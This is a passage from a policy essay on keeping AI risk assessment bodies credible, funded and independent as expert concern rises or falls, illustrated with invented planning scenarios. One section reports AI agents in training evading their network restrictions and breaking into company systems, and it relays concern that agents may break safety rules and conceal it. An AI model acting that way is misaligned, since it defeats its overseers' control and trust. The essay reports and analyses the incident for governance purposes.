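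A government that has approved a text finds it harder to disown later. But approval takes time, and it would let either the United States or China, whose companies develop nearly all the leading models, delete a sentence it disliked. As a workable compromise, governments could choose some of the questions and leave the answers to the experts. Governments would then have to reply publicly, as the U.S. transportation secretary must reply to accident investigators. The UN resolution lets the panel's co-chairs hear the Assembly's views up to twice a year, but it doesn't require any government to respond to the findings.

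Staff can influence a text too. The panel's secretariat sits mainly in a UN office that does its own policy work on AI, an arrangement many governments had hoped to avoid. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) partly addressed this by making its editors and drafters answer to the panel on matters of substance.

### One agreed view or a range

The General Assembly wanted the UN panel to represent different fields and regions, and the panel describes its task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreement. Its preliminary report includes a note that the text reflects a "broad consensus" and that members need not endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that this smooths over disagreement among 40 experts instead of explaining it.

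The 2025 International AI Safety Report gave a range of expert views on loss of control, as quoted in e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more*. Some experts thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest chance but considered it serious enough to deserve attention. This is more useful than a single vague sentence, but an official still can't tell from it how many experts hold each view or whether the numbers are changing.

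Suppose an assessment body asks its 40 members each year whether the yearly chance of a $400 billion AI disaster is above 2 per cent, the level at which licensing paid for itself in the earlier example. Ten members say yes one year and 18 the next, a rise from 25 to 45 per cent. In both years, all 40 might sign a statement that such a disaster cannot be ruled out. An official who read only that statement would miss the rise, and would also miss a fall from 18 to 10.

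Requiring everyone to agree also gives more power to members with a stake in the result, because any one of them can hold out for softer or more alarming wording. If the body instead publishes a count of how many members hold each view, that member can change a count by only one.

Supporters of an agreed text argue that politicians act more readily on a clear statement, and that lobbyists can quote a lone dissenter as proof that the experts are divided. Publishing vote counts and reasons addresses much of this concern. A vote of 38 to 2 is hard to present as an even split, and readers can judge whether the two have a good argument. For example, the NTSB's members vote on the cause of an accident, and those who disagree can attach a statement to the report. The geneticists who hid their differences over radiation in 1956 protected their authority for a time, but readers couldn't tell how uncertain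 the safe doses were.

When a panel reports how many of its members hold a view, it should publish that count next to surveys of other researchers, because the count covers only the panel. Where members agree, the panel should say so plainly, because inventing a minority view for balance would be as misleading as hiding a real one.

### Should a conference build the consensus?

Bommasani, writing before the UN panel existed, argues that reviewing evidence and forming a consensus are separate jobs, and that nobody was doing the second for AI policy. He thinks the International AI Safety Report should keep reviewing evidence and that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, should lead the effort to form a consensus. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, and researchers submitted over 25,000 papers the following year. He proposes a standing working group, a conference section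 for policy papers, and public debates with surveys of participants before and after.

Bommasani answers two objections. The first is that policy is not a scientific conference's business. He replies that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and shapes what researchers regard as credible. The second is that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who cannot agree on a risk may still agree on how to measure it. His two suggested topics are well chosen for this, since one is which tests of AI models deserve trust and the other is how to set the thresholds that decide which models a law covers.

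The conference is less suitable for judging the gravest risks. Bommasani accepts that it depends heavily on industry money and that many of its attendees and leaders work for AI companies, though he thinks rules like those for reviewing papers could manage the conflicts of interest. Its members also know much more about machine learning than about epidemics, power grids or governments, which help determine the size of a disaster.

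Even without issuing a joint statement, NeurIPS could help a planner a great deal by surveying its members. A yearly survey with the same questions, sent to the same people where possible, would show whether opinion was moving. Surveys before and after a debate would show which arguments changed minds. An assessment body could publish the results.

### How quickly: the September 2026 brief

The IPCC takes six to seven years to complete each cycle of reports, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes about three. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than four months after its first meeting, and says its next annual report is due in May 2027. Between reports, it can publish short briefs on new developments.

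The panel soon had a reason to publish a brief. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around their network restrictions and broke into parts of the computer systems of OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An OECD database lists the incident under 21 July as *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). The panel published its brief on 21 September, 62 days after that date.

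The panel drew on accounts from both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research, according to its page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not show that people could keep control of more capable ones. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), gives the neglect of basic cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. The panel was more worried that current training methods may give agents aims nobody intended, and that agents may then break safety rules they understand and conceal it.

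The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when it might happen, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar problems but made no recommendations.

Two months is fast for 40 people on several continents, and it meant that an official deciding in October what to do about such agents had a review to consult. But the speed also meant less checking. The panel released an "advance unedited" version as world leaders met in New York, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel's promise to post corrected versions next to the old ones reduced the harm an error could do.

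Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticise the brief's emphasis. They argue that the agents did what their training and surroundings encouraged, that words such as "sacrifice" give software human motives, and that the companies' legal liability would be reason enough to act without any contested claim about catastrophe. They have a point about emphasis, since the press release is mainly about loss of control and barely covers the company's decisions. But misalignment and corporate misbehaviour are compatible explanations, because a company can choose its training methods carelessly and the resulting agents can then behave in ways it did not intend. The panel itself wrote that the agents' goals followed from deliberate corporate choices.

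Accident investigators avoid part of this problem by publishing in two stages. The NTSB usually publishes the basic facts of a crash within about 30 days and its finding on the cause a year or more later. An AI panel could publish the facts of an incident within a month and its interpretation some months later, after outside review, since a year's delay would usually be too long for AI.

The panel was probably right that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of losing control. It could still have asked each member whether the incident had made them more worried, less worried or neither, and published the totals. These would have recorded members' opinions without forecasting the risk, and officials could have compared them with the answers after the next incident or a long period without one.

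### Getting evidence from companies

A panel that reviews published research can see only what companies have published, and the UN resolution gives its panel no power to demand anything else. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the panel's finding that safety tools often rely on the limited test data that companies disclose. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's claims about AI's abilities depend heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them.

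The EU's scientific panel has a better route to information because it can ask the European Commission to require it from the developer of a general-purpose model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The panel must first convince the Commission that it needs the information, so its access still depends on the officials it advises.

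In late 2026 two companies let outside evaluators work inside them. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared these evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each examines an agreed subject and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

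These evaluators can see much more than the UN panel can, but they are less independent than bank examiners. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and banks must admit them by law. AI evaluators are there because a company invited them, and an evaluator that expects to lose its access may soften its criticism without being asked. Evaluators choose this work partly because they worry about AI, so their interpretations need checking too.

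Redactions make both problems harder to spot. Readers of METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic, for example, could not tell whether the evidence the company removed would have made the situation look better or worse.

The air-pollution dispute suggests a way to protect secrets without requiring the public to trust one evaluator. Harvard did not publish its volunteers' records, but it let a team it had not chosen examine them and publish whether the result held. A law could require AI companies to give an assessment body each unredacted evaluation in confidence. Reviewers with no stake in the company or the original evaluator would then publish whether the hidden evidence supported the conclusion, and how many of them disagreed. The law could also limit any delay in publication to a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, so that a company could fix a security flaw before the public learned of it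 but could not hold back a finding until it had replaced the model.

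## Keeping money, powers and public trust when opinion swings

In November 2023 the United States and Britain each announced an institute to test advanced AI models. Three years later the American institute is on its third name, has no permanent head, receives about $10 million a year and has stopped publishing most of its results. The British institute has about eight times that budget and is due to get more. The institutes diverged because politicians treated them differently, not because expert opinion on AI's dangers differed between the two countries. Planners therefore have to consider what will protect such a body after its founders leave office.

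### What makes a policy last

Researchers who study why some policies survive hostile governments usually point to the policies' legal basis, their funding source, who benefits from them and what people have already invested in them.

A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. Repealing a statute takes a vote of both houses of Congress, and in practice usually needs 60 of the 100 senators.

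A body with its own income does not have to win a budget vote every year. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, draws its money from the Federal Reserve. This helped protect the bureau from legislators who wanted to shrink it, but its own leaders and Congress could still reduce its funding. In February 2025 a new acting director declined the next payment, and in July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half.

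The people who benefit from a policy can be a stronger defence. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress but failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, partly because millions of voters had health insurance through it. The money and effort that businesses put into adapting to a policy can also protect it. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argues that airline deregulation lasted partly because companies had reorganised their business around it. The 1986 tax reform, which removed many tax breaks, had few organised defenders, and Congress later added new breaks.

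AI safety rules have few obvious beneficiaries, because people can't tell when a rule has saved them from a disaster. Planners can create obvious beneficiaries, for example by having a testing body regularly warn hospitals and power companies about security flaws. Those organizations would complain if the warnings stopped.

The same features can keep a bad rule in force. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Chemists later learned to detect traces far too small to matter. In 1988 the EPA tried to disregard negligible risks from pesticide residues in processed food, but in 1992 a federal court ruled that the law did not allow this. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues from the ban until 1996. The EPA's greenhouse gas finding had the opposite weakness, since a single agency could withdraw it.

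Laws that are hard to change do the least harm when they protect the means of finding out about a hazard. Legislators can therefore safely make a testing body's existence, minimum budget and right to publish hard to remove, while keeping limits on what developers may build easier to change or giving them a sunset clause.

### Two institutes since 2025

The American institute outlived Biden's order because the Commerce Department had set it up inside its standards agency, NIST. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the change "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, said the core mission would continue and had bipartisan support.

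The centre continued testing, but according to NIST its duties now include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This gives the centre a reason to play down the dangers of American products.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

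Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, partly because of hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The same month, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Republican senator Ted Budd objected to the publishing restriction. His office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that open findings help researchers and asks the White House to let CAISI work alongside the security agencies.

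By November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and Burns's successor had resigned. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

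| Date | Change | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order | Election |
| February 2025 | Britain renames and refocuses its institute | Government priorities |
| June 2025 | The US renames its institute | New government's priorities |
| April 2026 | The White House removes CAISI's director | Politics, including hostility to Anthropic |
| June 2026 | CAISI stops publishing model assessments; security agencies get classified testing | Concern about models' hacking abilities, and a preference for secrecy |
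| October 2026 | Britain promises its institute another £120 million | Security incidents during AI testing |

None of these changes happened because experts decided AI was safer than they had thought. The first four were political. The last two followed evidence that models had become more capable. Britain responded by giving more money to a body that publishes its findings, and the United States moved part of the work to agencies that keep their findings secret. A public assessment body can therefore lose influence when concern rises as well as when it falls.

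Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers, but the centre could withhold the method and still publish the conclusion. The restriction also may not apply equally to every model. NIST's website lists an assessment of a Chinese model published on 16 June, a week after the first press report of the restriction. If the centre can publish results for foreign models but not American ones, readers will get a lopsided picture even if every test is sound.

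The centre still has capable staff. In mid-2026 they included Paul Christiano, a researcher who has warned of losing control of AI. Transformer put the centre's funding at about $15 million, counting half of a $10 million two-year loan, and estimated that the British institute had nearly six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million without saying how many years it would cover. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the increase to incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

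The same British package includes an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Such gifts let a lab do more with its budget, but a lab that depends on them will find it harder to criticise the companies.

### Bills written in alarm

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Sanders cited the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face that summer, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would ban superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has safety rules in place, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation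 to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes the ban as permanent. The bill has not become law.

The summary defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is based on danger and covers systems able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". The second is based on ability and covers systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the second definition, the ban would still apply if experts became convinced that people could safely control such systems. Supporters could reply that a ban should be hard to lift if a mistake might be irreversible, and that other countries are more likely to join a ban they expect to last. These are good arguments for the first definition but weaker ones for the second.

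In March 2026, Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the US Senate. It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI, whatever the evidence shows in the meantime. If concern faded, legislators would have less reason to write that law, and the moratorium could remain through inaction.

Rival bills focus on the testing centre. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to Transformer, it would authorise $100 million for CAISI and require leading developers to have a licensed auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's advice. Obernolte's narrower AI Security and Innovation Act would put the centre into law and raise its funding to $20 million.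 Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill to do this. A Senate proposal, summarised in Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would create a similar centre and let NIST keep its special hiring powers for technical experts until 2035.

| Proposal | If concern fell | If concern rose |
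|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Monitoring and an expert advisory board would still be useful; the ban would stay until Congress repealed it | Strong powers, but the new agency would have to start from nothing |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Mostly a cost, with no exit tied to evidence | Slower growth in computing power, but no new information about models |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Audits would help confirm that models were safe | Auditors and a larger centre would be ready, but states could not fill gaps for three years |
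| AI Security and Innovation Act | Nearly all of it would still be worth its cost | A secure but very small starting point |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Voluntary standards would still help buyers and developers | Easier hiring, but little power to make companies cooperate |

The House draft's limit on state laws would remove a useful backup, because a state reporting law such as California's keeps producing evidence while federal rules are weak. If Congress blocked state laws and a later government neglected the federal centre, the public could lose both sources of information.

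Putting the centre into law would not have prevented all of its troubles in 2026, since a president can still fire a director or pressure staff. A stronger statute would also give the director a fixed term with limited grounds for dismissal, although American courts have recently given presidents more freedom to fire officials. It could also set a deadline for publishing each assessment and require a written reason for anything withheld. Supporters may get another chance soon, as Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that one industry coalition wants action when Democrats take the majority in January.

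### Growing quickly if concern rises

Governments may have little time to expand an AI agency. The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that scientific agreement about AI risk could form much faster than it did for tobacco or climate change, because researchers have so much AI behaviour to study. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that Congress may do nothing for a while and then suddenly want a bigger AI centre after a frightening event.

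Money is the easier part to increase, though Congress can be slow to provide it even when both parties support doing so. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in January that CAISI could use more resources, according to FedScoop (2026). IFP, the think tank behind the low-regret recommendations, says $15 million is too little for the centre's existing tasks. Legislators tried to raise its funding to around $100 million in the June bill, but a House budget rule limited them to $20 million.

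Staff take longer to build up. If each experienced tester can recruit and train one newcomer a year, a team can at most double annually, so a team of 10 needs four years to reach 160 and a team of 40 needs two. At $300,000 a year per tester, keeping the extra 30 people costs $9 million a year. In the earlier example, licensing brought a net benefit of $3 billion a year when the danger was high. If licensing needed 160 testers, having it two years sooner would be worth $6 billion. Keeping the extra staff would therefore be worth the cost if the chance of needing them were above 0.15 per cent a year.

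Recruits also have to believe that the job will last. An AI researcher who gives up a company salary for government work takes a risk, and dismissing a director after four days makes the risk look larger. Britain has shown that a government AI body can grow quickly with political support. It announced a £100 million AI taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into an institute that November.

### What reversals do to trust

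An assessment body also needs people to believe it after it revises its conclusions. In May and June 2020, Kreps and Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans (*Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, 2020). They showed people different statements about COVID-19 models, then asked about their trust in science and whether models should guide policy.

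*Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), a Cornell University press release, reports that predictions of catastrophe initially raised support for using COVID-19 models by 21 per cent, mostly among people who knew less about science. But when the researchers told people that projections had later changed, the gain shrank, and in some cases trust in science fell. Messages that acknowledged uncertainty were less persuasive from the start, according to Dolan's *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models* (2020). An agency is therefore tempted to overstate its case, because it gains support immediately and risks losing support and trust only if it turns out to be wrong.

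The speaker mattered too. A quotation from New York's Democratic governor disparaging the models cut support for using them by 13 per cent, while criticism from Republicans had little effect. Kriner thinks this is because people expected Republicans to criticise the models. If the same applies to AI, a prominent safety researcher saying the danger had passed would change more minds than a company lobbyist saying so. These experiments measured immediate reactions to short texts, so we can't tell from them how long the effects last.

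German surveys in *An anchor in troubled times* found that trust in science jumped when the pandemic began and fell somewhat between April and November 2020. Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues (2023), in *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased*, surveyed over 2,000 British adults and found that average trust had risen but opinions had moved further apart. In the United States, 64 per cent of people had confidence in science in 2021, with 79 per cent among Democrats and 45 per cent among Republicans, according to Gallup figures cited by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences.

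Health advice changed repeatedly in those years, most famously on masks, and trust did not collapse. But the surveys cannot separate the effect of changing advice from the effects of lockdowns, deaths and party politics. A 2014 study by the communication researcher Rebekah Nagler looked more directly at contradictory advice about foods such as coffee, wine and fish. Americans who had seen more of it were more confused about nutrition and more likely to think that scientists keep changing their minds. People with those views were also less inclined to follow undisputed advice, such as eating vegetables. This is a correlation, so the doubts may have come before the exposure to contradictory advice. Still, it suggests that a badly explained reversal on one AI danger could make people less likely to heed warnings about others.

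### Do false alarms stop people listening?

Some people worry that AI experts are raising false alarms, and that the public will ignore them when a real danger arrives. Tornado warnings are a good way to test whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed more people in areas with more false alarms. Expected deaths were 12 to 29 per cent higher when the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, was one standard deviation higher. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of severe storms and found that those in counties with higher ratios were less likely to have protected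 themselves. Their result implies that the odds of doing so were about 18 per cent lower for every ten-point rise in the ratio.

In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) report four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken action. After a hypothetical false alarm, 58 per cent said they would be more likely to heed later warnings, although 44 per cent said they would be more critical of them.

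The first two studies are better evidence of how people behave, since one counted deaths and the other asked about recent storms, while many of the answers Lim and colleagues collected were about what people thought they would do. But it is not clear that false alarms caused the effect. Nearly two-thirds of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, even though more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People are unlikely to lose trust because of false alarms they haven't noticed, so the counties may have differed in some other way.

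People distinguish between kinds of false alarm. In Trainor and colleagues' interviews, some described a false alarm as a reasonable warning about a storm that changed course, while 35 per cent described it as a warning given without good reason, and a few spoke of lies. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) concludes that false alarms generally do not reduce the response of people who understand the basis for the warning. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) is less reassuring about hazards with many false alarms, but also concludes that openness from agencies can limit the damage.

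The cry-wolf worry about AI therefore has some support, mainly for warnings that people come to see as unjustified. One well-known candidate is OpenAI's warning about its language model GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version because people might misuse it, then released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still cite the episode as a false alarm, although OpenAI had presented the delay as a precaution and explained why it ended.

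AI warnings are also harder to judge than tornado warnings, which prove right or wrong within about an hour. Suppose an assessment body warns of ten unrelated dangers and correctly gives each a 5 per cent chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent. In that case the body would probably look as if it had been wrong ten times, even though its estimates were correct.

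A public body can be wrong more often without losing much trust if the measures it recommends burden people little. In the earlier example, a reporting duty was worth having if the yearly chance of disaster was above 0.6 per cent. At that level, no disaster would happen in about 99 years out of 100. A body that asked for a pause in development on such odds would damage its reputation much more, because people would remember what they had lost because of the pause.

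### What to say when the assessment changes

These findings suggest that an assessment body should prepare people for a change of view before it happens. Each estimate should come with a date, a range and a description of the evidence that would raise or lower it. When the estimate does change, the body should publish a notice that covers:

- what it said before, and what it says now;
- what changed, such as new evidence, a corrected error or new members;
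- which of its other warnings still stand;
- how many members disagree, and why.

A notice of falling concern might read, with invented figures: "In March we put the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack at 1 to 5 per cent. We now put it at 0.5 to 2 per cent, because defenders fixed most of the flaws our tests found. Our warning about biological weapons has not changed. Six of our 40 members think the old range is still right." A notice of rising concern should have the same form and be no more dramatic.

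The body should not claim it was right all along or apologise for an estimate that was reasonable at the time. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the bioethicist LeRoy Walters contrasts the gene-splicing scientists' early candour with the overly optimistic assurances the public received about donated blood early in the AIDS epidemic and about beef during the mad cow disease crisis.

The notice should also keep the assessment separate from the politics. If a government drops a rule because of its cost, the body should say that its estimate of the danger has not changed. If the danger has fallen, the body should say so even if the government wants to keep the rule. Publishing on fixed dates, even when nothing has changed, would help keep the public from taking every announcement as an alarm or an all-clear.

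## Testing a plan against swings in both directions

A plan that combines a switching band, an independent assessment body and a protected budget can still fail if experts change their minds in a way the planner did not expect, even if each part looks sensible. Planners can find some of these failures early by working through the plan on paper under several different futures. River and flood managers already do this because they also make long-lasting decisions without agreed probabilities.

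### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed a method called robust decision making. Ordinary planning starts with a forecast and picks the plan that would do best if the forecast were right. Lempert's team starts with the plan and looks for the conditions that would make it fail:

1. Officials and the people whom the plan affects list their goals, their options and the things they cannot predict.
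2. Analysts use a computer model to run each plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. They compare the plans' costs and weak points.
5. They change a plan to deal with its weak points, often by adding an action that starts when a warning sign appears, and run it again.

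A robust plan does reasonably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one. Analysts often measure this by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people. In 2010 the seven American states that share it began a study with the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs its largest dams, and tested plans against 23,508 possible futures. They found that supplies to the lower states became unreliable if the river's long-term average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres.) The river had been that dry before. The study also tested plans that added water-saving measures only when reservoirs or river flow fell below set levels. Adding them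 earlier prevented more failures but could cost much more. The states went ahead with measures that helped in most futures, but in many futures none of the plans was enough.

From 2000 to 2024 the Colorado River's flow averaged only 12.4 million acre-feet a year, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026). The agency needed new operating rules because the old ones expired in 2026. It found no scientific consensus on how likely each future was, so it tested every option against 400 sequences of river flow, some of which copied a sixteenth-century drought.

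The Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026) records that the states still did not agree on new rules. The government instead adopted a ten-year framework with fixed outer limits, such as annual releases of 5 to 12 million acre-feet from Lake Powell, and expects to reissue the detailed rules within those limits every two years. The tests could not settle who should lose water, but they let the government write rules without first settling how dry the river would become.

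### Mapping the points at which a plan must change

Dutch planners used to rewrite their flood plans whenever scientists published new climate scenarios. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed adaptive policy pathways partly to avoid this. They begin with the conditions under which a measure stops working, which they call its tipping point. A sea wall might be adequate until the sea has risen by one metre, and a barrier until it has risen by two. A new forecast then changes the date at which the wall will fail, but not the order of the plan. The method has five planning steps:

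1. Define success in terms that somebody can measure.
2. Find the tipping point of the present measures.
3. Do the same for each measure that could replace or reinforce them.
4. Draw the possible sequences like a metro map, showing where planners can change lines and which choices close off others.
5. Choose the first actions, the actions that keep later options open, and the signals that will show when to move on. Each signal must come early enough to leave time to build the next measure.

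The Dutch government uses this approach for its national flood programme. Engineers start preparing the next measure when monitoring shows that a predefined signal level has been reached, and officials review the standards every 12 years, according to IRGC.

Britain's Environment Agency used similar ideas in its 2012 plan for protecting London and the Thames Estuary, under which it expected to raise the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier by 2065. According to *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), the agency's ten-year review found that the sea was rising about as fast as the plan had assumed, but that the agency was closing the barrier more often. It therefore brought the upstream deadline forward to 2050. *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* adds that the agency will choose a long-term replacement for the barrier by 2040 instead of 2050, which leaves more time for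 planning and approval before the new defence has to work in 2070. The review also made one estimate more reassuring, cutting the projected loss of tidal habitat from 1,200 hectares to 598.

If the agency had watched only the rate of sea-level rise, it would have kept the 2065 date. People planning AI governance could likewise track how heavily safeguards are used as well as how dangerous the models seem, for example by counting how often companies' monitors have to stop an AI agent.

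### An invented AI risk office

The same approach works on a small scale without a computer model. Suppose that a country sets up an AI risk office with these features (the figures are invented):

- **Legal basis:** a statute creates the office and imposes the reporting rule directly.
- **Budget:** the statute guarantees $60 million a year for six years. Of this, $48 million pays for 160 testers, the number that licensing would need.
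- **Assessor:** a separate body publishes an estimate each January of the yearly chance of an AI disaster costing $400 billion.
- **Reporting rule:** large developers must always report serious incidents.
- **Licensing rule:** as in the earlier example, licensing costs $2 billion a year and breaks even at a yearly chance of 2 per cent. The office imposes it above 3 per cent, at a one-off cost of $3 billion, and lifts it below 1.5 per cent, at a one-off cost of $1.5 billion.
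- **Review:** in January of years 2, 4 and 6, the office compares the latest estimate with the switching band, and any change takes effect at once.

The planner runs the office through four scenarios. In one, concern fades because evidence shows that the danger is smaller than experts feared. In another, concern grows after a serious incident late in year 2. In the third, the true chance stays at 3.4 per cent, but an industry campaign persuades journalists and legislators that it has fallen sharply. In the last, experts stay split and the median estimate drifts up and down. The fading and campaign scenarios start with licensing in force, to test whether the office lifts it at the right time. The other two start without licensing, to test whether the office imposes it at the right time.

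The table gives the assessor's estimate for each year as a percentage and marks with an L the years when licensing is in force. The reporting rule is in force throughout.

| Scenario | Year 1 | Year 2 (review) | Year 3 | Year 4 (review) | Year 5 | Year 6 (review) | Change to licensing | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern fades | 3.2 L | 2.4 L | 1.4 L | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Lifted in year 4 | 1 year |
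| Concern hardens after an incident | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 L | 5.0 L | 5.0 L | Imposed in year 4 | 1 year |
| Campaign imitates erosion | 3.4 L | 3.1 L | 2.6 L | 2.5 L | 2.9 L | 3.3 L | None | None |
| Experts stay split | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 | None | None |

The campaign makes the assessor's estimate dip to 2.5 per cent, but it stays well above 1.5 per cent. In the fading and hardening scenarios, the office acts a year late because the estimate leaves the band between reviews. When concern fades, the country keeps licensing for an extra year at a net cost of $0.6 billion. When concern hardens, it misses a year of licensing that would have brought a net benefit of $2 billion.

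The planner can remove both delays by letting the office hold an early review whenever the assessor's estimate leaves the band. Allowing early reviews only after incidents would be a mistake, because it would speed up tightening but not loosening. No incident occurs when a danger turns out to be small. People should still carry out the review, because a single estimate can leave the band by chance.

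The reporting rule breaks even at about 0.6 per cent. In year 6 of the fading scenario, it falls short of that point, costing $50 million and preventing about $40 million of expected loss. A net loss of about $10 million a year is a reasonable price for finding out if the danger returns.

### Changing one part at a time

The planner can remove one feature at a time and rerun all four scenarios. The next table shows the expected six-year loss, in billions of dollars, compared with that of an office that changes licensing as soon as the estimate leaves the band.

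| Design | Concern fades | Concern hardens | Campaign | Experts stay split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| No band (switch at 2%) | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 | 6.6 |
| No independent assessor | 0.6 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 0 |
| Budget by yearly vote | 0.5 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0 |

When experts stay split, an office without a band imposes licensing in year 2, lifts it in year 4 and imposes it again in year 6. The changes cost $7.5 billion, and the three years of licensing bring a net benefit of only $0.9 billion.

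Without an independent assessor, the office has to rely on the figure in the news, which in the campaign scenario falls from 3.4 per cent in year 1 to 1.2 per cent in year 4. It therefore lifts licensing in year 4, which costs $1.5 billion, and loses a net benefit of $1.4 billion in each of years 4, 5 and 6. A campaign that exaggerated the risk would do similar damage. If the true chance were 1 per cent and the news figure rose above 3 per cent by year 4, the office would spend $3 billion to impose licensing and lose $1 billion a year by keeping it.

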